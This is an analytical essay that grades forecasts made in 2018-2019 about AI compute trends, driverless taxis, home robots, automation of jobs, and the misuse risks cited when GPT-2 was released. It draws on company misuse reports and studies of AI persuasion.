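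### Forecasts that deep learning was running out

OpenAI's data also gave sceptics an argument. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, which he revised five days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Garfinkel argued that the rapid growth in computing was bad news for AI. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if the computing behind that improvement had grown much faster than they thought, each doubling must have contributed less than they thought. Moore's law gives half a doubling a year and OpenAI's trend gives 3.5, so under OpenAI's trend each doubling produced only a seventh as much progress. Because growth that fast could not last, Garfinkel expected progress to slow down fairly soon, and thought that people would be "underwhelmed" by how far AI had got when it did. He compared AI to the drug industry, where spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has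 stayed level.

He was right about computing but wrong about progress, at least in language. He had, however, allowed for "major changes to the status quo" and given no date. In a footnote, he pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and would be a poor guide to future progress if the computing available to typical researchers mattered more. The footnote turned out to be the most useful part of the essay, because the next big advance came from models that used far less computing than the record.

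Other sceptics were blunter. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in a 2018 paper that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach general intelligence. Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, forecast an "AI winter" in a blog post that May, a collapse in interest and funding like those of earlier decades. Neither set a deadline, so neither forecast has a score. No such collapse has happened in the eight years since. Marcus's claim is harder to judge, because a defender could count any neural network that uses a search engine or a proof checker as a mixture of techniques.

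Brooks did give dates. The grades here are the author's own.

| Brooks's prediction, January 2018 | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Not a forecast: the deadline had passed |
| Technical press starts reporting on those limits | By 2018 | Not graded: one article would do |
| Popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Not graded: one story would do |
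| Investors see that they need more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Right, by default |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Depends on whether language models count |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns: laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2023 | Slightly too late if ChatGPT counts |
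| The same agent, in public use | 2025 | About two years too late if ChatGPT counts |

Three of these predictions are about what journalists and academics would say. Newspapers can announce the end of deep learning while it is still improving, so even if Brooks was right about the stories, that would not be evidence about the technology. The investor prediction could have failed only if investors had lost faith in plain deep learning before 2021, and they went on to put far more money into it.

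Whether Brooks was right about the "next big thing" depends on whether language models count. If they do, general agreement came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and his window was right. But language models are deep learning. If the next big thing has to be something else, it has not appeared, and the window is open for another year. Brooks seems to regard the matter as closed, since his 2026 update leaves no prediction dated before 2030 ungraded. His prediction reads as a forecast of deep learning's limits, but it could be judged correct because deep learning succeeded.

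ChatGPT became public on 30 November 2022, a month before the earliest date Brooks gave for even a laboratory demonstration of a good conversational agent. A strict grader could say that it did not carry long-term context, since at first it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Still, this prediction about language is the one where Brooks came closest to being wrong.

### What GPT-2 showed in February 2019

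Few people treated GPT-2 as a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner. The researchers surveyed in 2016 who answered again that autumn did not, as a group, expect human-level AI any earlier than they had before. Some forecasters attributed GPT-2 more to the large amount of data used than to the computing power.

GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a hundred times as many as the first GPT eight months earlier. AlphaStar, the system DeepMind soon trained to play a video game, took nearly 60 times as many as GPT-2. A company could therefore have scaled up GPT-2 dozens of times without using more computing than AlphaStar, so there was reason to expect further scaling. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and used about 160 times as much computing, but less than three times as much as AlphaStar.

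Nobody could be sure in 2019 that a larger model would be much better, but there was some evidence for it. Sevilla and colleagues cite work from as early as 2017 on how performance improves with scale. Larger language models then reached several of the milestones in the 2016 survey sooner than researchers had expected.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

OpenAI's trend tracked the largest training run in the world, which in 2017 and 2019 was for a game-playing program. Such a program creates its own training data by playing, which takes enormous amounts of computing, and it learns to play only one game. Language models used far less computing, so they had more room to grow. From the first GPT to GPT-3, training compute rose about 17,000-fold in two years, a doubling every 1.7 months, while the world record hardly moved. Those two models overstate the growth rate, because the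 first was tiny. But anyone who watched only the record would have concluded that AI had stalled, just as the abilities that most people now associate with AI were arriving.

Better methods added to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of two to six each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computing, that is equivalent to growth of 10 to 30 times a year with fixed methods, which roughly matches or exceeds OpenAI's original trend. The comparison somewhat understates progress in 2018, because methods were improving then too and OpenAI's figure excludes that. Even so, a forecaster whose estimate of computing growth was off by a factor of two a year could have made up for it by allowing for better methods.

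Most forecasts of AI abilities did not start from computing power. Respondents to the researcher surveys seem to have gone by how hard each task sounded. A forecast of computing power would have made their dates more accurate only if they had also known how much each doubling would improve AI's abilities, and in language the improvement was much larger than Garfinkel's argument implied.

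## Did driverless cars, robots and job losses arrive when expected?

Language models reached several milestones sooner than researchers had expected, but driverless cars came much later than carmakers had promised. Most of the promises still in effect in 2018 and 2019 were for 2020 or 2021. Driverless taxis arrived some years after that, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs most of them. How late they were depends on what counts as driverless, because people in control rooms still help the cars.

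### What the companies promised

Brooks wrote his predictions in reaction to executives' forecasts on a web page that he copied on 27 March 2017, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020). Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* lists similar forecasts. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York in 2017. Nissan promised cars that could handle city intersections and heavy traffic by 2020, and Ford promised driverless cars in high-volume commercial operation by 2021. Axios' *The race to the finish for self-driving cars* adds target dates of 2020 for Volvo and 2021 for BMW.

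These companies meant different things by "autonomous". Ford meant level 4 on the industry's scale, a car that needs no driver within a limited area and in suitable weather. Toyota's 2020 promise covered only getting on and off highways and changing lanes, so missing it would not have been equivalent to missing Ford's.

Brooks reported in both 2024 and 2026 that no company on his list had met its date. Brooks (2024) counted 17 dates that had passed and six still to come. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counted 18 that had passed out of 20, and wrote that none of those 18 promises had come true even late. The two totals, 23 and 20, don't match.

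Some companies had already become less optimistic about driverless cars by the end of 2019. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that year that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020). In November the head of Daimler, which makes Mercedes-Benz cars, announced a "reality check" and questioned how much money driverless cars would earn.

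Musk, by contrast, said he felt "very confident" of having robotaxis the next year, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019). He was speaking at a Tesla investor event, which Reisinger (2019) dates to 22 April 2019 in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*. Owners would send out their cars to pick up passengers, and Tesla would take 25% to 30% of the fares. In the fuller version in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), he conceded that regulators would not approve the cars everywhere but said there would be over a million "next year for sure". Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020.

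There were none to eat. Musk gave no percentage, but if "for sure" means 95%, his Brier score for the forecast is 0.90.

### What was on the road in late 2026

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. It began offering the public rides without an employee on board in January 2026, and by June it had about 20 cars running that way, according to Liu (2026) in China's *National Business Daily*. Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its purpose-built taxis, in Texas by late November, although riders had spotted only 518 of them. The registered Cybercabs amount to about a thousandth of the fleet Musk had promised for 2020.

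Waymo is much further ahead. It served five US cities at the end of 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number at 14 on 2 September 2026, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) had counted 13 metropolitan areas a day earlier, so the total depends on the definition. Some of the new cities began with a waiting list. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride from 14 October.

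In one October week, Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, and Musk declared victory. Nationally, Waymo was still driving about seven times as many miles a week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports a total of 10 million miles for Tesla and more than 200 million for Waymo, and notes that Tesla did not explain whether its figure includes miles with a supervisor on board.

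Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless taxi service in a big city centre, and was selling rides in San Francisco in 2023. That October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and California suspended its driverless operations. General Motors, which had put more than $8 billion into Cruise, shut it down in December 2024.

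### How Brooks grades himself

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) opens with the view that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Every 1 January since, Brooks has reprinted his tables and coloured in the dates that can now be judged. Green marks a date that was right, red a date that was too late and blue a date that was too early.

A no-earlier-than prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. His car table has 18 predictions, and the only one with a "by" date is that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. The other 17 could never be wrong for giving too early a date. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" for each of his predictions about flying cars and electric cars would have been right on all of them so far.

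Brooks (2019) saw this problem and wrote that he might turn a green date light blue if the event still hadn't happened years later. His prediction for electric cars shows that a green date can hide how optimistic he was. He said they would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In July 2026 he marked the prediction as right but called it "probably wildly optimistic".

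He is also the only judge of his predictions. His old scorecards are still online, so anyone can check them, and there are small discrepancies. He says he has never changed the text of his original predictions. But in the 2019 and 2020 scorecards, he predicted that the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major city would come no earlier than 2022, and in later ones the year is 2021. This is probably a copying error, though it makes the prediction safer.

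Brooks made other changes deliberately. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing", for developments that resemble what he had predicted would take much longer, but that he thinks fall short of what people had been promised. In his revision of late July 2026, he dropped the long tables and graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 before their dates had passed. He also has a business interest in the subject, as the founder of a company whose warehouse robots, he says, work without remote operators.

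One prediction he graded early was that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not see it growing fivefold in 2027. By September it was already in 14. To reach 50 by the end of 2027, it would need to grow about 3.6-fold in 16 months, which is a slower percentage rate than it managed from January to September. But it added only nine cities in those eight months, and at that pace it would have 32 by the end of 2027. He will probably be right, but he did not need to grade the prediction 18 months early.

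### The taxi that was due in 2032

The hardest case for Brooks is his prediction that a driverless taxi service letting passengers choose where to get in and out would come to a major US city no earlier than 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". At the start of 2024, after the Cruise suspension, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) treated sceptics of driverless taxis as vindicated. A year later Brooks wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this, 8 years earlier than I predicted". But he left the prediction open because people help the cars.

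Driverless cars do get help from people. The *New York Times* reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that there were 1.5 workers per car. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded in 2023 that remote staff assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time. He said the cars often solved the problem before anybody looked, and that he thought the staff count included cleaners and mechanics. Waymo has remote workers who can, for example, tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. It also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

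A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars could depend on human help. The cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked streets.

Remote workers matter to Brooks because a driverless taxi is meant to save the driver's wages, and each remote worker reduces that saving. He had already set this condition in January 2019, before Waymo was carrying passengers in cars with no driver on board, when he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

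However, remote staff who answer a car's requests for help are not operating it. By Vogt's own figure, Cruise's cars drove without any help at least 96% of the time, and Waymo's staff give instructions while the car drives. Brooks also relaxed his rule in July 2026, but only for the prediction about 50 cities, where he now accepts services with remote helpers. He was confident that Waymo would miss 50 cities on either definition, so he did not expect the change to affect the result. If he had relaxed the rule for the 2032 prediction too, he would have had to colour it red.

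The wording of the prediction gives him a better defence, because Waymo decides where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house, so the choice of location isn't completely free. By the author's grading, the service that existed in 2024 was close enough to count, which makes the prediction about eight years too late, because the car has no driver, San Francisco is a major city, and the prediction allowed for a restricted area. A grader who insists on door-to-door service could still leave the prediction open.

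The table sets Brooks's grades beside the author's own.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Brooks's grade | Author's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | No earlier than 2025 | Right | Right: Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, without the shared use |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called in July 2026 | Probably right, but not yet due |
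| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in one major city | No earlier than 2032 | Open | About eight years too late |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | First date right; second "in grave danger" | The same |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called in July 2026 | Probably right, but not yet due |
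| Robots in use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | Right, called in July 2026 | Probably right, but not yet due |

### Robots in the home

Brooks's case is stronger on robots. He wrote in July 2026 that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot doing even one of the tasks he had listed for elderly care, such as getting a person in and out of bed. On parcel delivery, he pointed to a 2019 film of a humanoid robot climbing out of a van and up three steps, and thought real deliveries were hardly closer seven years later. Food-delivery robots already run in some cities, but each delivery needs someone to load the food, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator on call.

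He is not neutral here either, having built humanoid robots for decades and sold thousands of them to factories. But other people in the business have become more cautious too. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* story in which leaders of humanoid-robot companies played down their industry's hype. Robots learned to run roughly on schedule, as the Beijing half-marathon showed, but running doesn't require them to touch anybody.

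*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) argues that people get dates wrong because they confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment. According to the paper, a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, before deployment starts. This explains the carmakers' errors quite well, but Brooks's own 2032 date less well, because he overestimated how long a working taxi would take to reach its first big city.

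### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the opposite mistake. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50% to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

He lost all the bets. At the deadline, Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified. Waymo and Cruise both had waiting lists in San Francisco, and Cruise's services in other cities were small. Waymo reached its tenth city between January and August 2026, so by the author's own grading the bets were about three years too early. Brooks's forecast that driverless services would not reach ten cities before 2025 was much more accurate.

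Christiano's dozen lost bets were all on one event, so they count as a single piece of evidence. His 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better, and a 10% forecast would have scored 0.01. But he wrote in 2023 that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, and that he should have said 30% to 40% given the evidence he had in 2016. The technology and the regulations were far enough along that a few different decisions could have changed the date by years, and the pandemic had set ride-hailing back. One result can't settle whether he is right, but having lost the bets gives him a reason to say the outcome was close.

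Christiano did not think the loss showed that experts in general had been wildly overconfident. Most people he asked in technology and universities thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it seemed crazy. High company valuations did not prove overconfidence either, since even a modest chance of success could justify them. The remaining evidence was vague headlines and Musk's claims. Christiano's sample was small and consisted of people he happened to talk to, but it doesn't contradict Brooks's list, because executives can promise driverless cars by 2020 to impress investors while their engineers privately doubt they will arrive by 2023.

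He also disagreed with the popular view that driving is easy for AI, and that slow progress there means harder work is much further off. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving might turn out to be as hard for a machine as engineering. He also rejected the popular view that unreliability will hold AI back everywhere, because a driver has to get a long series of snap judgments right, while a programmer can run tests and fix mistakes. The milestones support him so far, since AI managed simple coding years before the researchers' dates, while folding laundry was behind schedule when last checked.

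He concluded from the loss that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is wider than an outsider would guess from test scores. He decided to give only somewhat more weight to sceptical expectations, because he thought his other AI forecasts had missed in both directions about equally often. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts. The specialists he most respected on that subject thought 30% was too low, whereas those he most respected on driverless cars had thought his estimate for the cars was too high.

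His next forecast for driverless taxis was much closer. In July 2023 his median estimate was that they would reach ten of the 50 largest US cities in two and a half years, or by about January 2026. Waymo had five cities in January 2026 and at least ten by the end of August, so his forecast was less than a year too early if cities with waiting lists count.

### A forecast of jobs for 2022

In 2018 people also worried about how automation would affect work, and often cited truck driving. The 2016 survey's dates for automating it are only now arriving, but the best-known employment forecast of the time was for 2022. It appeared in *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The Forum surveyed large employers and extrapolated from their plans, estimating that a new division of labour between people and machines might displace 75 million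 jobs by then and create 133 million.

Nobody can score those two numbers. The Forum attached no probability to them and advised caution about the assumptions. No statistical office records whether a job disappeared because of a machine, a competitor or a change in taste, so there is no count to compare with the 75 million. Total employment can't test the net gain of 58 million jobs either, because the world's workforce grows every year anyway and a rise would not show that machines had caused it. The pandemic's effect on jobs in 2020 also far outweighed any effect of automation.

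Employers surveyed for the same report estimated that machines did 29% of working hours on the tasks in their industries in 2018 and expected 42% by 2022. Employers surveyed for the Forum's 2023 edition estimated that machines did 34% of business tasks. The reported rise was five percentage points instead of the expected 13, so the forecast was too early. The comparison is loose, because the question changed from hours to tasks, the companies were not all the same, and both figures are employers' impressions of their own workplaces.

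## Did language models cause the harms feared when GPT-2 was released?

OpenAI listed four ways to misuse GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. People have since misused language models in all four ways, but mostly several years later and with far more capable systems. The political effects that people feared most have usually been small where researchers have measured them. The warnings of 2018 and 2019 were more accurate about whether harms would happen than about when they would happen or which technology would cause them.

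### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), along with its training data and training code. It published a version about 8% of that size. It worried that people might use the full model to write false news stories and spam, impersonate others online, and flood social media with abusive or faked posts. It was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision, and it knew that some researchers could rebuild it. OpenAI aimed to limit who could do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the risks.

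Some critics compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had made fakery easy long before. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute was withholding the largest versions of a similar model, Grover.

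OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-sized August version's text 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. Outside such tests, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

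OpenAI was right that machine-written text is hard to detect, a difficulty many people later underestimated. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and it thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. It flags 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the human ones, so about five in six flags are false. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven flags would be false.

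The delay did not keep the technology scarce for long. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model five times its size. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Some people still recommend staged release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But when Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, someone leaked the model 12 days after the company first offered access.

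### The forecasts behind the worry

Many of these fears had appeared a year earlier in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 researchers. It considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecast period ended in early 2023. Three of the researchers, including Miles Brundage and Dario Amodei, later co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. The two documents are therefore not independent forecasts.

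They mainly argued that AI would reduce the labour attacks require. A phishing email tries to trick its reader into giving up a password or money. An attacker can send a crude one to millions of people, or research one victim and write a convincing message, but doesn't have time to research and write to millions individually. AI that does the research and writing removes that trade-off, so more people can attack, more often, and target victims who weren't previously worth the effort. The researchers applied the same reasoning to hacking, drone attacks, surveillance and personalized political propaganda.

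The report by Brundage and colleagues is nearly impossible to score. They wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be feasible in five years. They also described the attacks to expect if nobody developed adequate defences, so a successful attack would fit the report, and the absence of attacks could be credited to good defences. The only figure came from a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, which is a share of respondents rather than a probability. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI attack at the time, and noted that it can be hard to tell an automated attack from a human one.

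Warnings about deepfakes, which are recordings or images faked with AI, focused on the US presidential election of November 2020. Adam Schiff, who chaired a congressional committee, described a "nightmarish" scenario for the campaign, and Senator Marco Rubio compared the threat of a realistic fake video with that of aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. In one survey, 42% of people thought it very or extremely likely that deepfakes would be used to mislead voters that year. But a year before the vote, the security company Nisos reported that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term.

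Nisos was right. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) calls its forecast a clear minority opinion and quotes a commentator who described deepfakes' role as "little more than a cameo". Most of the warnings used "could" or "imagine", so they can't be given Brier scores, but anyone who acted on them prepared for a bigger threat from deepfakes than the election brought.

### What happened to each predicted harm

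From 2024 on, the most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned. These reports cover only misuse that OpenAI noticed on its own service, so they would miss someone running a downloaded model on a private computer. The company also has an interest in showing that it catches abusers early. No comparable reports exist for 2020 to 2023, so a lack of known cases in those years is weak evidence that there were none.

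**Mass-produced disinformation.** Propagandists do use language models, as Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports, but they usually reach few people. One campaign, which OpenAI first reported in October 2024, posted videos with an AI newsreader under the name Newstop Africa. By August 2025, its main X account had 172 followers, and its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

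The pattern continued in 2026. In June OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. One produced comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, and posed as Chinese immigrants, workers and students in the United States. The other spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put this second group in Category 1. In August OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel, whose ranking of countries by "sovereignty" favored Russia. It too seems to have reached small audiences.

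The exception came in October, with a Russian campaign in Latin America described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to fake leaked documents, but much of what their sham research centre published was original work by local staff who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An Iranian campaign in the same OpenAI report invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The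 campaign that spread furthest therefore owed little to mass-produced text. Getting people to read propaganda seems to have been a bigger obstacle than writing it, which was the obstacle people in 2019 feared language models would remove.

The forecast of impersonation and fraud has held up better. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had used an imitation of an executive's voice to take about €220,000 from a British energy company, though nobody has proved that software produced the voice. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked colleagues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who automated the writing of convincing résumés, each tailored to a job advertisement, to get remote work under false identities. Brundage and colleagues had this kind of personalized, inexpensive attack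 in mind. Faked voices and faces come from other kinds of AI, so holding back GPT-2 would not have affected them.

**Phishing and spam.** Nobody can reliably count AI-written phishing emails, because a good one looks like any other email. OpenAI found one group that used its models both for a fake news outlet and for social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). It could judge the reach of the group's public posts but lacked the evidence to judge its social engineering. Spam is easier to see. In February 2023, just as the five-year window of the 2018 report closed, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because of a flood of machine-written stories. The senders wanted to be paid, not to harm the magazine, but the effect was close to what the 2018 report called a denial-of-information attack, in which noise drowns out real messages.

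**Cyberattacks.** The GPT-2 announcement did not list hacking as a risk, and GPT-2 could not have helped much with it. The 2018 report forecast automated hacking soon. The clearest public case came in November 2025, almost three years after the report's forecast window closed. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations, with people stepping in only at a few points. There were probably earlier, smaller cases that nobody published.

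In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and viewers quickly recognized it as fake. In January 2024 a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Nobody has shown that a fake decided an election. The 2018 report also expected that good forgeries would make it easier to dismiss real evidence. This had happened by January 2019, when soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after a real video of President Ali Bongo that, as Meneses recounts, they believed was fake.

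The grades in this table are the author's own.

| Predicted harm | By 2020 | By 2023 | By late 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced disinformation | None known outside tests | Little public reporting | Frequent, usually with tiny audiences | Too early; wrong model; effect overstated so far |
| Impersonation and fraud | One disputed voice fraud | No good count | Large individual losses | Right about whether; wrong model |
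| Phishing | Talk, no known cases | No good count | Known attempts, unknown effect | Cannot be graded |
| Spam | Talk, no known cases | Visible floods | Widespread | About three years too early for GPT-2; on time for the 2018 report |
| Cyberattacks | None documented in early 2018 | Little public reporting | State-backed attack with a coding agent | Two to three years too early |
| Faked video of politicians | A minor role | Crude fakes | Better fakes, mostly audio; no election known to have turned on one | Too early for 2020 |

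OpenAI didn't say when the four misuses it warned about might happen. But holding a model back for nine months would have made little sense unless the company thought somebody might misuse it within about that time, so the table lists its warnings as forecasts for 2019 and 2020.

### How much can a chatbot change people's minds?

The audiences may be small only because propagandists have not yet found the best way to use the technology. Experiments can show how persuasive AI would be if people paid attention to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), volunteers rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and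 stood to win up to £1,000. The AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters coached against it fell to zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

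These are strong results, but they depend on people agreeing to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. The researchers built a chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' existing views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

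Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The 1-point shift could be no effect, since its 95% range runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

The main reason was lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never had such a conversation. If the hidden argument affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains part of the gap, but a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a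 real argument.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for hidden persuasion by a general-purpose chatbot, but it is less reassuring about campaigns that text voters openly. The researchers picked basic income because few people have firm views on it, so opinions might shift less on issues where people have made up their minds. But a real company could keep trying to persuade hundreds of millions of users for years, and a shift of even one point could matter in a close vote. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

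### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses argues that the 2020 election was free of malicious deepfakes because so many people had predicted them. The warnings pushed Facebook and Twitter to adopt rules against manipulated media early in 2020. California banned deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election, Texas passed its own law, and voters became more suspicious. Meneses adds that the same approach might not work elsewhere. One could similarly argue that nobody misused GPT-2 because OpenAI had held it back.

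A quiet election alone cannot show whether precautions prevented disruption or the danger was always small. If deepfakes had a 40% chance of disrupting the election and precautions cut that to 10%, the chance of a quiet election was 90%. If the danger was only ever 5%, the chance was 95%. These chances are so close that a quiet election should hardly favour one explanation over the other. A forecaster who had put the risk without precautions at 40% would get a Brier score of 0.16 after a quiet election in both cases, even though the forecast was exactly right in the first and far too high in the second.

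Other evidence weakly suggests that the danger was smaller than feared. The precautions were not strong enough to stop a determined faker, since the winner of Facebook's contest for deepfake detectors missed more than a third of the fakes. Twitter put warning labels on 300,000 misleading tweets around the election, but its summary did not mention deepfakes. Meneses also collects some explanations much simpler than his own, such as that deepfakes were expensive and risky to make, and that misleading edits and plain lies worked well enough.

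GPT-2 offers a slightly better test because the precaution ended in November 2019, when OpenAI made the full model available for anyone to download. If withholding it had been the main thing preventing misuse, misuse should have surged after the release, but no large campaign built on GPT-2 has come to light. A more likely reason that none has been found is the one OpenAI gave that month, that models would become more attractive to abusers once their writing was more reliable and coherent. The nine-month delay may still have helped platforms and researchers prepare, but nobody has measured that.

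The argument is stronger for the years since. AI companies now ban accounts and train their models to refuse some requests. In the June 2026 case, OpenAI reported that its models would not write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Warnings like those of 2018 probably had some influence on these practices, which may partly explain why campaigns stay small. Testing this would require comparing campaigns that use models with these safeguards to campaigns that use models without them, and company reports miss the second group.

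### Harms that nobody listed

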